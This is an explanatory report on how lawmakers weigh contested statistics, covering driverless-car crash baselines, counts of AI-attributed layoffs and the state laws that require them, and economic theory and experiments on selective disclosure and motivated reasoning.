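Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, runs driverless taxis in six American metropolitan areas. Its chief safety officer told the Senate Commerce Committee on February 4, 2026, that Waymo had 10 times fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers, and 5 times fewer in which an airbag deployed (Peña, 2026, *Written Testimony*). Tesla's witness at the hearing said that Tesla cars go 5.1 million miles between major collisions with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) engaged, against a US average of 699,000 (Moravy, 2026, *Testimony of Lars Moravy*). That is about a sevenfold difference, but the software requires a human driver to watch the road and take over when necessary.

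| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible for driving | Software alone | The human driver, assisted by software |
| Human baseline | Same cities, road types and conditions | US average |
| Adjustment for driver age | None stated | None stated |
| Crashes counted | Serious injury, any injury, pedestrian injury, airbag | "Major" and "minor", not defined |
| Miles per crash | Not given | Given |

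Waymo's baseline is much better, but Peña gave only the ratios, so a senator could not check the arithmetic from the testimony. Tesla supplied the rates but compared them with a poor baseline, because supervised software may do a larger share of its driving on freeways than people do. Freeways have no cross traffic and few pedestrians, so cars travel more miles between crashes there regardless of who is driving.

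An invented example shows how much the mix of roads can matter. Suppose human drivers have 1 crash per million miles on freeways and 4 on other roads, and do 30 percent of their driving on freeways. Their overall rate is 3.1 crashes per million miles, or one every 323,000 miles. Suppose a software system crashes 25 percent more often than people on both kinds of road, but does 80 percent of its driving on freeways. Its overall rate is 0.8 × 1.25 + 0.2 × 5 = 2 crashes per million miles, or one every 500,000. The software drives about 55 percent farther between crashes, even though it crashes more often than people on each kind of road.

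In this example, even driving only on freeways would make an average driver look just 3.1 times as safe, so the mix of roads alone would not explain Tesla's sevenfold gap. But other differences also make the software look safer. Teslas are newer than the average American car, and a driver who sees trouble coming may switch the software off or take over. Moravy's statement that the software drives in the broadest range of conditions describes the variety of roads, not how many miles it covers on each.

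Tesla's testimony included a useful outside check. The insurer Lemonade had cut its per-mile rates by about half for Teslas using the software. An insurer loses money if it overestimates safety, so the discount is some evidence that these miles are safer. The discount is much smaller than the 86 percent that a sevenfold reduction in crashes might suggest, though insurers have other costs and may keep part of the saving. These figures don't cover Tesla's driverless taxis, for which Moravy gave no crash rate. Drive Sweden, a Swedish transport program, counts 14 reported incidents in the taxis' limited service in Austin and judges that the taxis do not yet outperform human drivers, but the count is hard to interpret without the miles driven.

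The type of crash being compared also matters. People often settle minor bumps without calling the police, while companies running driverless cars must report many minor collisions to federal regulators. Counting every contact for driverless cars but only police-reported crashes for human drivers would therefore make the software look worse than it is. Crashes that deploy airbags are a fairer comparison because airbags deploy whether or not anyone calls the police. However, hitting a pedestrian may not set off an airbag. Waymo's separate figure of 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians covers some of the crashes that airbag counts miss.

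No crash rate covers everything a legislator might care about. *Waymo to defend self-driving safety record, warn on China* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that federal agencies were investigating Waymo cars that passed parked school buses. Passing a school bus illegally is dangerous even when nobody gets hit. Nearly 200 million driverless miles is also too few to say much about deaths alone, because human drivers would have had only two or three deaths over that distance at the American average of a little over one per 100 million miles.

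The right baseline for judging the safety of driverless cars depends on the decision. The average for human driving includes teenagers and drunk drivers. Someone deciding whether to take a driverless taxi should compare it with a taxi driver, who is probably sober and experienced. Someone deciding whether more Waymos would make the streets safer needs to know whose driving they would replace.

Smith (2026), in *Opening Statement of Professor Bryant Walker Smith*, told the same senators that driving in the United States is twice as deadly as in Canada and Australia. Neither country achieved its lower death rate with driverless cars. This doesn't weaken Waymo's claim to be safer than American drivers, but a senator who wants fewer deaths can compare driverless cars with other policies.

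### A test for baselines

A staff member can check most comparisons with four questions:

1. **What is on each side?** Write down the years, the place, the unit and who or what is included. If the witness's statement doesn't supply one of these, ask. Tesla's "major collision" needs a definition before anyone can compare it with another company's count.
2. **Would the two numbers match if the thing made no difference?** Miles per crash on freeways and on all roads would differ even if software drove exactly as well as people.
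3. **Does the answer survive a small change?** Move the end year from 2024 to 2025, or replace a state with one utility's territory, and see whether the conclusion still holds.
4. **Where does the number fall in its range?** If it is the highest or lowest estimate, as the $444 and Loudoun County's 31 percent are, ask for the other end and for the conditions attached to each.

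## Can a law produce the missing numbers?

A law can make companies report what they know, but few companies know how many of their jobs AI has eliminated. In March 2025 New York began asking employers that file notice of a mass layoff whether automation had contributed. Over the following year more than 160 companies filed notices, and none answered yes. Yet in the first eleven months of 2025, employers across the country publicly blamed AI for 54,694 planned job cuts.

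Both sides in the dispute over electricity prices had good records and chose different baselines, but nobody has good records on jobs lost to AI. Lawmakers have instead heard a private firm's tally, a forecast that Senate staff got from a chatbot, and studies that find little effect so far.

### 142,393 or 100 million

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that employers pay to help laid-off workers find new jobs, publishes the tally. Each month it adds up the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts from January to November 2026, 2.6 times the number for the same months of 2025, according to *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026). AI's share of all announced cuts grew faster, from under 5 percent to 21 percent, partly because the total shrank. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) counts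 692,510 cuts of all kinds, down 41 percent. More than half of that drop came from government, where mass layoffs had raised the 2025 total. If the total had stayed the same, AI's share would have reached 12 percent.

The tally counts planned cuts, and one large plan can dominate a month. CME Group (2026), an exchange operator, reports that employers cited AI for 38,579 cuts in May, but urges caution because the tally does not separate imminent layoffs from distant ones. *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN, gives 20,992 for November, more than 16 times October's figure. Procter & Gamble said in November that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. If Challenger put that plan under AI, as seems likely, much of the November figure is jobs that have not yet been cut.

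Lawmakers have also misread the tally. In a report on AI and jobs, the office of North Carolina Democrat Rep. Foushee (2025) quoted Challenger's total of more than 1.1 million job cuts. Employers had attributed only about a twentieth of those to AI. They attributed 293,753, more than five times as many, to DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting drive, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025).

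The sponsor's memo for a New York bill on AI reporting, which appears in Smith Moses' *Businesses Must Report AI Hiring*, cites research suggesting that AI "was responsible for almost 55,000 layoffs in 2025". The memo puts this at nearly 5 percent of all layoffs in the country, but the 5 percent is a share of announced cuts. Federal surveys record well over a million layoffs and firings a month, so the share of all layoffs is well under 1 percent. The 55,000 figure also counts layoffs that employers attributed to AI, which the memo presents as layoffs that AI caused.

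The largest number is a forecast. In October 2025 the Democratic staff of the Senate committee on health, education, labor and pensions wrote that AI and automation could destroy nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade (Senate HELP Committee minority staff's *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers* (2025)). That is about three-fifths of all American jobs. The Hill's *Almost 100M jobs could be lost to AI, automation* reports that the staff asked ChatGPT to predict the effects. A chatbot will produce a figure whether or not there is evidence for it, and a different wording of the question might produce a different figure. Human forecasters also disagree widely, but a reader can usually check their assumptions. Spread evenly over the decade, the losses would be more than 60 times Challenger's pace for 2026, but they may not come evenly, and nine years of the decade remain.

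On the other side, CFi.CN reports that several studies have found no mass unemployment from AI so far, although layoffs are relatively more common at large companies that adopt it and early-career workers are more affected. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) compares employers' statements with labor market data and finds that the data do not support them. But national data could hardly confirm or refute job losses this small. The American labor force has roughly 170 million people. If AI had eliminated 142,393 jobs and nobody who lost one had found another, the unemployment rate would have risen by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The studies and the tally can therefore both be right.

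### Why nobody ticked the box

New York added its question to an existing form. Under the federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act and similar state laws, larger employers must give notice before a mass layoff. According to the National Law Review, the New York form asks whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed, and an employer that ticks the box must name the technology.

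The result may mean that AI rarely causes mass layoffs. If automation had contributed to 1 percent of layoffs and every employer answered honestly, the chance that none of 160 companies ticked the box would be about one in five. If it had contributed to 5 percent, the chance would be about one in 4,000. Challenger's national share for 2025 is also roughly 5 percent, but that is a share of jobs rather than companies, and a few large employers may account for most of it. The empty boxes are therefore compatible with a small AI effect. They are harder to explain for automation in general, which the question also covers, because companies were using it to replace workers long before chatbots.

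Employers have good reasons to leave the box empty, since ticking it invites bad publicity and trouble with unions, and leaving it empty has no downside. Many may also be unsure what counts. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella interviewed, said that without clear guidance "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". SHRM, an association of human resources managers, had noted in *NY Proposes AI Layoff Disclosure Rule Under WARN Act* that the data would depend on employers identifying the cause themselves and reporting it accurately.

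Companies can have the opposite incentive in public announcements. A company that has lost customers or hired too many people looks better to investors if it describes its layoffs as a move to AI. Challenger's tally uses the reasons companies state, so it will include some of these layoffs. The same employer could blame AI in a press release and leave the box empty on the state's form. Comparing the two for each company would be an easy way to find out how often that happens.

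### Which layoffs count?

Since New York's experiment, Connecticut and California have passed reporting laws. New York's legislature has passed a second, broader one, and two versions of a federal bill are before Congress. These measures use different tests for linking a layoff to AI.

| Rule | Status | What employers report | Link to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York layoff notice | Since March 2025 | A tick, and the technology's name | Automation "contributed" |
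| Connecticut layoff notice | Since October 2026 | Whether the layoffs have the link | "Related to" AI or another technological change |
| California SB 951 | Signed September 2026 | Number, occupation and place of layoffs, job functions, kind of AI | "In whole or in substantial part" |
| New York AI Labor Information Act | Passed June 2026, awaiting the governor in August | Yearly estimates of jobs lost, gained and left unfilled | "In full or in part" |
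| Federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Before Congress | Quarterly figures on layoffs and other job effects | Largely due to AI |

Suppose a bank loses a big client in the same month that its new chatbot starts handling a quarter of customer calls, and it lays off 60 call center workers. Connecticut would count all 60 because the layoffs are "related to" AI. The federal bill would probably count none, because the lost client was the main cause. In California, the answer would depend on whether a quarter is a "substantial part". If the bank had offices in both states, Connecticut's official data could show more damage from AI than California's, even though the chatbot did the same thing in both.

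California changed its test as SB 951 moved through the legislature. An early draft covered jobs eliminated "in whole or primarily" by AI or automation, and applied to layoffs of 25 workers or more, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. By late June, according to Thomson Reuters (2026), the bill covered only layoffs of 50 or more that AI or automation had caused "in whole", which would have excluded nearly every real case. The final text uses "substantial part" and keeps the 50-worker threshold. GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026) prints the final text below a summary that still describes a 25-worker threshold and 90 days' notice, although the law requires 60 days. The summary is marked as verified two days after the governor signed the bill.

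Which job losses a law counts matters as much as the test it applies. California's law covers layoffs of 50 or more people within 30 days at a site with at least 75 employees. A company that laid off 45 people every other month would cut 270 jobs in a year without filing a notice. Layoff notices also leave out jobs that companies never fill, which may be how AI affects many young workers. The earlier version of SB 951 would have made employers give notice when they stopped hiring for a type of job because of AI. The final version calls for a single report on hiring from the state's employment department by January 2028.

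New York's AI Labor Information Act covers more. Every company doing business in the state that is publicly traded or has more than 50 employees would have to estimate how many workers it had displaced because of AI, how many it had hired, and how many vacant positions it had decided not to refill. But the estimates would count people who lost some hours together with people who lost their jobs, so a clerk who works two hours less a week would count the same as one who was dismissed. The act also doesn't specify whether the estimates cover workers in New York or everywhere, so a national retailer could include workers displaced in Ohio unless New York's labor department rules this out when it writes the forms.

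### Who checks the answers?

Discussing the New York act, Republican state senator George Borrello asked how an employer would know that AI was the cause, according to The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). To answer exactly, a company would have to know how many people it would have employed without AI. Its answer would therefore be a causal estimate rather than a descriptive statistic, even if the law required the company to report it.

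The act does little to discourage careless answers. A company that doesn't file can be fined up to $500 a day after it has had 90 days to correct the failure, but there is no penalty for a bad estimate. A company that files a row of zeros has probably complied. California's law makes an honest answer more work than an evasive one. An employer that blames AI must put a statement about technology displacement at the top of its notice and list the details, while an employer that blames the economy adds nothing.

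The details California requires could still be the basis of a real check. Employers must name the job functions that AI will take over and the type of system that will do so. An inspector could see a year later whether the software was doing the work or the company had hired people to do it again. Human Resources Director reports that Challenger and the labor data firm Lightcast similarly advise that a company's AI layoff plan must name the work that AI changes. But SB 951 requires the employment department only to publish summaries of the notices. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 951* (2026) reports that the department estimated an April draft would cost it $1.8 million to set up and at least $400,000 a year to run. Inspections would add to that cost.

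Legislators could avoid most of the problem by asking employers for facts instead of causes. They could ask every large employer for its headcount by occupation, how many people it hired and laid off, and which tasks it had given to AI. Economists could then compare similar companies that did and did not adopt AI. Their estimates would also have weaknesses, since companies that adopt AI differ in other ways, but other researchers could check them. New York's act would require companies to describe how they use AI but does not list total headcount among the required data, so the department would have to add it to turn the estimates into rates.

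The federal bill raises the same choice. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, announced it in November 2025. It would require major companies and federal agencies to report every quarter, and the Labor Department to publish the results, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2025). CIO Dive adds that the reports would be due within 30 days of the quarter's end, which leaves little time to study causes. In the same announcement, Hawley said experts project that AI could drive unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within five years, but he did not name them. Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat who co-led the House version in June 2026, made a more modest argument for the bill, that nobody yet knows when or how much AI will change the workforce.

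### When a new rule moves the number

Even a good reporting law makes the first years of its data hard to interpret. The REPORT Act, which became law in May 2024, required online companies to report child sex trafficking and the online enticement of children to NCMEC, as they already had to report abuse images. Companies filed 8,480 trafficking reports in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, more than twelve times as many. NCMEC calls this "a direct result" of the Act, and most of the rise surely did come from the new duty. The two totals can't show whether trafficking itself rose, fell or stayed the same.

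NCMEC also describes the new total as a more realistic reflection of how many children traffickers exploit online. It is probably closer than the old total of 8,480, which came from a period when companies could choose whether to report. But the total counts reports, and several reports can concern one child, while others may turn out to concern none. In the same article, NCMEC puts enticement reports at 1.4 million in 2025, up 156 percent in a year, and presents this as a continuing rise. It does not mention there that the REPORT Act made those reports compulsory too, partway through the baseline year.

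NCMEC could roughly separate the two effects by publishing yearly totals for the companies that were already filing trafficking reports in 2023. If those companies' reports had doubled while the overall total rose twelvefold, most of the increase would have come from companies that started reporting because they had to. Even the doubling might reflect more careful compliance, as with the AI companies that began screening their data, so it would be an upper limit on the real change.

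AI layoffs will soon raise the same difficulty. Giella gives July 2027 as the start date for California's law, although its text sets none. Before then, the state's official count of AI layoffs is zero because the state hasn't asked employers to report them. If employers then report thousands, a campaigner will be able to say truthfully by 2028 that California's official count rose from zero to thousands in a year. If they report as few as New York's employers did, a company lobbyist will be able to say that official figures show almost no AI layoffs. Both claims would be harder to make if the department printed the start date on every quarterly summary, along with the total number of layoffs for which employers filed notices and the number for which they gave some other reason.

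## Does competition between interested parties bring out the truth?

Competition between interested parties tends to bring out the facts when the parties want opposite things, both have the data, and anyone can check their claims. It is much worse at showing which of several true numbers a lawmaker should use. Economists study the question with models in which an informed party decides what to tell a listener, and they have tested some of these models in experiments where people play for money.

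### Why a biased advocate might disclose everything

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) found that a single biased party may be enough to give a decision maker all the relevant information, although many people assume that rival parties are needed. This can happen when the party's claims are verifiable and the decision maker is sophisticated and knows what the party wants.

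Suppose a trade association has surveyed its members about how many hours a month a typical company would spend complying with a proposed AI law. The answer is 10, 20, 30 or 40, and a legislator considers each equally likely. The association wants her to believe the highest number it can. It can publish the survey or say nothing, but it can't change the result, because anyone can check the responses. The legislator knows the survey exists.

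If the legislator ignored the association's silence, she would assume the average, 25 hours. An association that found 30 or 40 would therefore publish. She can work this out, so she concludes from silence that the answer is 10 or 20, which averages 15. An association that found 20 now does better by publishing too. Only an association that found 10 has nothing to gain by publishing, so she knows from silence that the answer is 10. Economists call this unraveling. If a campaign group wanted her to believe a low number, the unraveling would start from the other end, with 10.

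### What stops the unraveling

If nobody can check the claim, an association that always wants a higher number will say 40 whatever it found, and the legislator learns nothing. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that a biased adviser can still convey some information if the bias is small. In a standard version of their model, the truth is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the adviser wants the listener's estimate to be a fixed amount above it. If that amount is 10, the adviser can credibly say only whether the truth is above or below 30. An adviser who knows that the truth is 29 wants the listener to estimate 39. Saying "above" would lead the listener to estimate 65, the middle of the range from 30 to 100, which is too high even for the adviser. If the amount is 25 or more, the listener can't learn anything from what the adviser says.

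Forecasts, such as the Senate staff's 100 million lost jobs, are the most common uncheckable claims in lawmaking.

Unraveling can also stop because the legislator doesn't know whether the association has the data. Suppose there is only an even chance that it ran the survey, and an association that didn't can't prove it. An association that found 10 or 20 can now pass for one with no survey. Half the time there is no survey and the best estimate is 25. A quarter of the time the association is hiding a 10 or a 20, which average 15. After silence, the legislator should therefore estimate:

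*(½ × 25 + ¼ × 15) ÷ ¾ = about 22 hours*

If the association publishes nothing, the legislator will estimate a number above 20, so an association that found 20 prefers to stay silent. It would still publish 30 or 40. If the true number is 10, she will believe it is more than twice as high, even though her reasoning is sound. New York's layoff notices have a similar weakness, since an employer that leaves the automation box empty may not know whether automation played a part.

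The association can also withhold a low result when the legislator isn't skeptical enough. If she infers nothing from its silence and keeps her estimate at 25, an association that found 10 or 20 will not report it, even when she knows the survey exists.

### Why opponents help

If a campaign group that wants a low number also has the survey, it will publish a result of 10 or 20, and the association will publish a result of 30 or 40. The legislator therefore learns the true number whichever it is, even if she doesn't suspect that a silent party is hiding something. Milgrom and Roberts concluded that when the parties' interests are opposed enough, competition can reduce or even eliminate the listener's need for skepticism and prior knowledge. But a second trade association would not help her, because it would want to hide the same results as the first.

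Opposition can also bring out the truth when each side chooses which studies to commission. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) analyzes lobbyists who try to persuade a politician by ordering reports from experts of their choice, where whatever one side gains the other loses. Full disclosure by everyone is always an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing course alone. Once one side has revealed the whole truth, the other can't change the politician's mind by commissioning a vaguer report. There may be other equilibria in which the politician learns less.

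*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why two partisans may gather evidence better than one neutral investigator. Suppose a committee hires one consultant to look for evidence both for tightening a rule and for loosening it. The committee can't see how hard she works, so it pays her a bonus if her evidence leads to a change. Once she has found evidence for tightening the rule, she has a reason to stop, because evidence for loosening it would cancel out the first finding, the rule would stay as it was and she would lose the bonus. If the committee instead hires two consultants and pays one when it tightens the rule and the other when it loosens it, each has a reason to keep looking for evidence on her own side.

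Lawmakers can hear from opposing advocates without paying them, since companies and campaigners already want opposite outcomes. But this competition helps bring out the truth only if both sides can afford research. If an industry can pay for a cost study and the campaign group opposing it can't, the committee gets a study from only one side.

Opponents also need to reach the legislators who heard the original claim. Political scientists had long wondered why lobbyists spend much of their time with legislators who already agree with them. Austen-Smith and Wright (1994), in *Counteractive Lobbying*, proposed that they do it to counter opponents lobbying the same legislators. Data on which senators groups lobbied in the 1987 fight over Robert Bork's nomination to the Supreme Court supported the idea. A lobbyist for AI companies who gives a bill count to a senator friendly to regulation should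 therefore expect a campaigner to follow with a smaller count. The same reasoning suggests that a senator lobbied by only one side may never hear the rebuttal.

### When a rival makes an advocate say less

An additional advocate can also leave a decision maker worse informed, even if the two advocates want opposite outcomes. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) shows that the effect depends on whether it costs more to disclose evidence or to hide it.

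In an invented example, publishing a study would move a legislator's opinion 10 points in an association's favor, but preparing it would cost the association as much as 8 points are worth. If the association is the only advocate, it publishes. Now suppose another group will also present evidence. The association believes its own study, so it expects further evidence, on average, to move the legislator toward the same conclusion, even if it comes from an opponent whose bias she has to discount. If the other group's evidence would move her 5 of the 10 points anyway, publishing gains the association only 5 more. That is less than the cost of preparing the study, so the association keeps it to itself.

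Competition encourages disclosure when hiding evidence is expensive. For example, if the association hides a bad result, the legislator's view might be 10 points too favorable to it, while the risk of a fine for hiding the result matters as much to the association as losing 8 points. With no rival, the association hides the result. If a rival's evidence would remove half of the legislator's error, hiding the result gains the association only 5 points, which is less than the risk of the fine, so it discloses. Such fines can be large. In January 2015 the US road safety regulator fined Honda $70 million for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years.

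When neither disclosing nor hiding information brings any expense or penalty, an advocate discloses just as much with a rival as without one, though the legislator still benefits from whatever the rival tells her. Kartik and colleagues see their results as a reason for caution about adversarial court procedures, where preparing evidence is often expensive, and the same caution applies to legislative hearings. Inviting another witness won't necessarily make the existing witnesses more forthcoming. A penalty for withholding data should make them more forthcoming, especially when a rival might reveal the truth anyway.

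### Five valid counts

So far there has been only one true number for the parties to reveal or hide. Most technology disputes involve several true numbers, and each side can truthfully cite the one it prefers.

Suppose a state legislator asks how many companies a bill on AI in hiring would affect. Five counts are valid:

| What the count includes | Companies |
|---|---|
| Companies that sell AI hiring software in the state | 40 |
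| Employers that use it to reject applicants without human review | 300 |
| Employers that use it to rank applicants | 500 |
| Employers that use it anywhere in hiring | 900 |
| Employers that advertise on websites where AI decides who sees the job | 12,000 |

Opponents of the bill say it would affect 12,000 companies, and supporters say 40. If the legislator knows that each side looked at all the valid counts and reported the one that best supported its position, she can infer that no valid count is below 40 or above 12,000. That range is enough if she would vote for the bill even at 12,000 companies. If she would vote for it at 1,000 companies but not at 10,000, she has to read the bill to see which companies it covers. If it regulates employers that rank applicants with software, the correct count is 500.

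Averaging the two claims gives 6,020, which is more than six times as high as four of the five counts. The average also ignores the three middle counts. If they were 9,000, 10,000 and 11,000, the two sides would still quote 40 and 12,000, and the average would still be 6,020, which would be far too low.

Splitting the difference, as the Kefauver Committee did with its two estimates of gambling, also rewards exaggeration. Opponents of the hiring bill could raise the average to 15,020 by finding a valid count of 30,000, perhaps by including everyone who advertises a job online. Supporters could lower the average by at most 20, because a count can't be below zero. The method therefore favors whichever side wants the larger number.

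Averaging makes more sense when the numbers are repeated measurements of the same thing, with errors as likely to be too high as too low. Even then, two extremes chosen by the parties are not a fair sample. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) compares a court that bases its estimate on the most favorable evidence from each side with a neutral investigator who averages a sample. Neither was always better, because the parties know more and the investigator is unbiased.

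Choosing one side's number instead of averaging can also bias the result. Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz (2016), in *Adversarial Decision Making*, modeled a court that must choose between two interpretations of the same evidence and can't always tell which is more likely. A party that moves further from the most likely interpretation wins less often but gains more when it wins. On balance, the court's decisions favor the party with the less likely, more extreme interpretation. The bias disappears as the evidence grows or as the court gets better at telling good interpretations from bad ones.

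Listeners also learn less from the true number most favorable to the speaker when the speaker had more numbers to choose from. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) tested this on 414 students at Columbia and New York University in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*. A computer picked a red or a yellow urn with equal probability. In the red urn, 45 percent of the balls were marked A and 10 percent D. In the yellow urn, 10 percent were marked A and 45 percent D. The rest of the balls in each urn were marked B or C. A sender saw the urn's color and a number of balls drawn from it, and could show one or three of them to a receiver, who guessed how likely the urn was to be red. Senders earned more for higher guesses, and receivers did better when they guessed accurately.

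If the sender has drawn one ball and shows an A, there is an 82 percent chance that the urn is red. If the sender has drawn ten and always shows the best, that chance falls to about 60 percent, because even a yellow urn usually produces at least one A in ten draws. With 50 draws it is barely above 50 percent, so the receiver learns almost nothing.

Most senders picked their best balls. On a scale from 1 for a D to 4 for an A, senders who could show one ball averaged 2.31 after one draw, counting a hidden ball as a D. They averaged 3.63 after ten draws and 3.61 after 50. If everyone had shown their best ball, the average after 50 draws would have been 4.00, but a minority refused to show misleading balls when the urn was yellow. Receivers grew more skeptical as the number of draws rose, but they guessed too high in every version of the game.

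A rule requiring senders to show a ball would have changed little. Senders with a single ball hid it about a third of the time, but those with 10 or 50 to choose from nearly always showed one. Receivers also knew how many balls the sender had drawn, whereas a legislator rarely knows how many other counts a trade association could have quoted. She can ask the association, and she can ask each side to produce a number using the other side's definition.

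### Rivals in the laboratory

Sheth (2019), in *Disclosure of information under competition*, ran an experiment at the University of Nottingham that closely resembles the survey example. Each sender received a number from 1 to 5 and either revealed it or stayed silent, and a receiver then guessed it. Senders earned more when the receiver guessed high, so by the logic of unraveling they should have revealed everything except the 1s. In some sessions each receiver faced one sender. In others she faced two and named the one she preferred, who then had a 75 percent chance of being the one who got paid. In all, 173 people took part, and senders revealed their numbers at these rates:

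| Number | One sender | Two rival senders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 9% |
| 2 | 25% | 41% |
| 3 | 71% | 85% |
| 4 | 91% | 98% |
| 5 | 97% | 98% |

Competition clearly increased disclosure, mostly of the middle numbers, but senders with a 2 still hid it more often than not. Receivers earned more with two senders because they had to guess less often, not because they became more skeptical. Their guesses after silence were about the same with one sender or two. Since the average hidden number fell from 1.85 to 1.62 when a second sender was added, their guesses were probably further off with two senders.

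In Sheth's experiment, both senders wanted high guesses and competed to be chosen, like two companies selling similar products. A company and a campaign group arguing over a bill want to push legislators' guesses in opposite directions, and the theory gives more reason to expect full disclosure in that case. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how listeners respond to silence than about how much legislators learn from opposing sides.

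Competition can even make listeners less careful. Penczynski, Koch and Zhang (2025), in *Disclosure of Verifiable Information under Competition*, found that sellers disclosed more when they had competitors, but buyers became more naive, which offset the benefit. Describing the situation to buyers as competitive was enough to make them more naive. The researchers compare this to people taking more risks when they feel protected. If legislators react similarly, a hearing with a witness from each side could make them less inclined to question either side's numbers.

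Experiments with competing experts have given mixed results. In *Nothing But the Truth?*, Boudreau and McCubbins (2008) found that experts competing to persuade jurors told the truth often enough for the jurors to make better decisions, which game theory had not predicted. In *Competition in the Courtroom*, Boudreau and McCubbins (2009) found that hearing competing experts was not enough to make unsophisticated people decide as well as sophisticated ones. In *Welfare and competition in expert advice markets*, Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari studied two equally informed senders with opposite interests who could misreport the facts at a cost. Receivers made no better decisions with two such senders than with one. Competition may have helped more in Sheth's experiment because senders there could only tell the truth or say nothing.

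### The theory and the three disputes

The theory fits the fight over state AI bills quite well. Anyone could look up the bills, the sides wanted opposite things, and critics rebutted the count of 1,000 within weeks. But neither side counted the laws the moratorium would have blocked, perhaps because a high number would have been awkward for both. It would have helped supporters show that states had many rules, but it would also have shown how many of them the moratorium would block. Opponents who had said there were few state AI laws could hardly warn that Congress was about to block hundreds.

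In the dispute over the cost of the EU's AI Act, the researchers who had produced the data behind the €31 billion figure rebutted it, and Mueller attacked their untested assumption of 10 percent. Each side found the other's worst assumption, but neither classified real systems. The theory would lead us to expect this when research costs much more than criticism.

No informed opponent challenged the count of AI-related child abuse reports. Amazon and NCMEC could both have corrected it, but neither had much to gain, and disclosure was bad for Amazon. Lawmakers didn't know that anything was missing, so they had no reason to be suspicious of the silence. Reporters corrected the count, along with Pfefferkorn, a researcher with no stake in a higher or lower number. Once Senator Grassley had asked Amazon about its reports, a refusal to answer would have looked like an admission.

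## How do legislators respond to conflicting evidence?

Politicians often change their minds when researchers show them good evidence. In Brazil, mayors who attended a 45-minute talk on a cheap way to collect more tax were 10 percentage points more likely to be using it 15 to 24 months later. But politicians are more likely to misread evidence that contradicts their views. In one Danish experiment, the city councilors with the strongest views read a simple table correctly about 92 percent of the time when it supported them and 57 percent of the time when it didn't.

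The models of competing advocates mostly assume that the listener understands the evidence. Experiments on politicians and their staff test that assumption, but most of this research deals with schools, care for the elderly, taxes or rent control, and little of it concerns technology bills. The main experiments also gave each politician one body of evidence, not two statistics from opposing sides.

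### The same table with different labels

Danish city councils run schools, roads and care for the elderly, and Danish parties disagree about how much of this work private companies should do. In November 2014 researchers emailed all 2,445 councilors, and 954 took part. The researchers first asked for the councilors' views on public and private services. Later they showed each councilor a small table of invented satisfaction figures for two schools, or for two road maintenance suppliers, and asked which performed better.

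The table gave numbers of people, so councilors had to work out the rates themselves. Suppose a similar table lists 600 satisfied and 200 dissatisfied parents at a public school, and 252 satisfied and 48 dissatisfied parents at a private school. The public school has more satisfied parents, but its satisfaction rate is 75 percent, compared with 84 percent at the private school. A councilor who hopes the public school did better can compare 600 with 252 and not work out the rates.

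Some councilors saw the suppliers labeled only A and B, and 73 to 77 percent of them answered correctly. Their politics made no detectable difference. Others saw the suppliers labeled "public" and "private". In that group, the councilors with the strongest views were right 84 to 98 percent of the time when the table favored the side they preferred, but only 38 to 61 percent of the time when it favored the other side. The survey had no "don't know" option, so guessing would have been right 50 percent of the time.

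Because the researchers assigned the labels at random, the results are good evidence that the councilors' views affected how they read the numbers. The pattern was clear in three of the four comparisons, and the difference in the fourth was in the same direction but could have been due to chance. A sample of 1,006 Danish citizens made similar mistakes two years later.

Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, in which people process information in a way that leads them to the conclusion they want. Other explanations are possible. A councilor who had dealt with private contractors for years might have given that experience more weight than one table, although the question asked for a judgment based on the table alone. Partisans also tend to treat factual survey questions as a chance to express an opinion, and these councilors faced no consequences for a wrong answer about invented schools.

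More evidence did not bring the councilors closer to agreement. In a third experiment, they compared two rehabilitation providers using figures for one, three or five kinds of treatment, and the better provider was ahead by about the same margin every time. When the private provider was better, the gap in correct answers between its strongest supporters and its strongest opponents grew from 28 percentage points with one set of figures to 50 with five, because the supporters improved while the opponents changed little. The gap also widened when the public provider was better, but that increase was not statistically significant.

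Politicians can also read a number correctly and decide that a different one matters more. In a related experiment, left-leaning politicians generally ranked academic results below students' well-being as a goal for schools. When they saw evidence that public schools had better academic results than private ones, they ranked academic results above well-being. Of these experiments, this one most resembles the usual dispute in technology lawmaking, where both sides have accurate numbers and disagree about which to use.

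### When politicians have to justify an answer

If politicians misread evidence out of carelessness, making them explain their conclusions might help. Around the time of the first survey, 889 Danish councilors compared two suppliers of care for the elderly, with satisfaction rates of 83 and 75 percent. The researchers told some of them in advance that they would have to write an argument suitable for someone who disagreed. A sample of citizens did the same task in 2016.

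| Group | Correct when the evidence most opposed their views | Correct when it most supported their views | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Councilors, no justification | 57% | 92% | 35 |
| Councilors who had to justify their answer | 44% | 98% | 54 |
| Citizens, no justification | 32% | 83% | 51 |
| Citizens who had to justify their answer | 47% | 81% | 34 |

The duty to justify made the councilors more biased. Citizens became less biased, though the evidence for that improvement is weaker.

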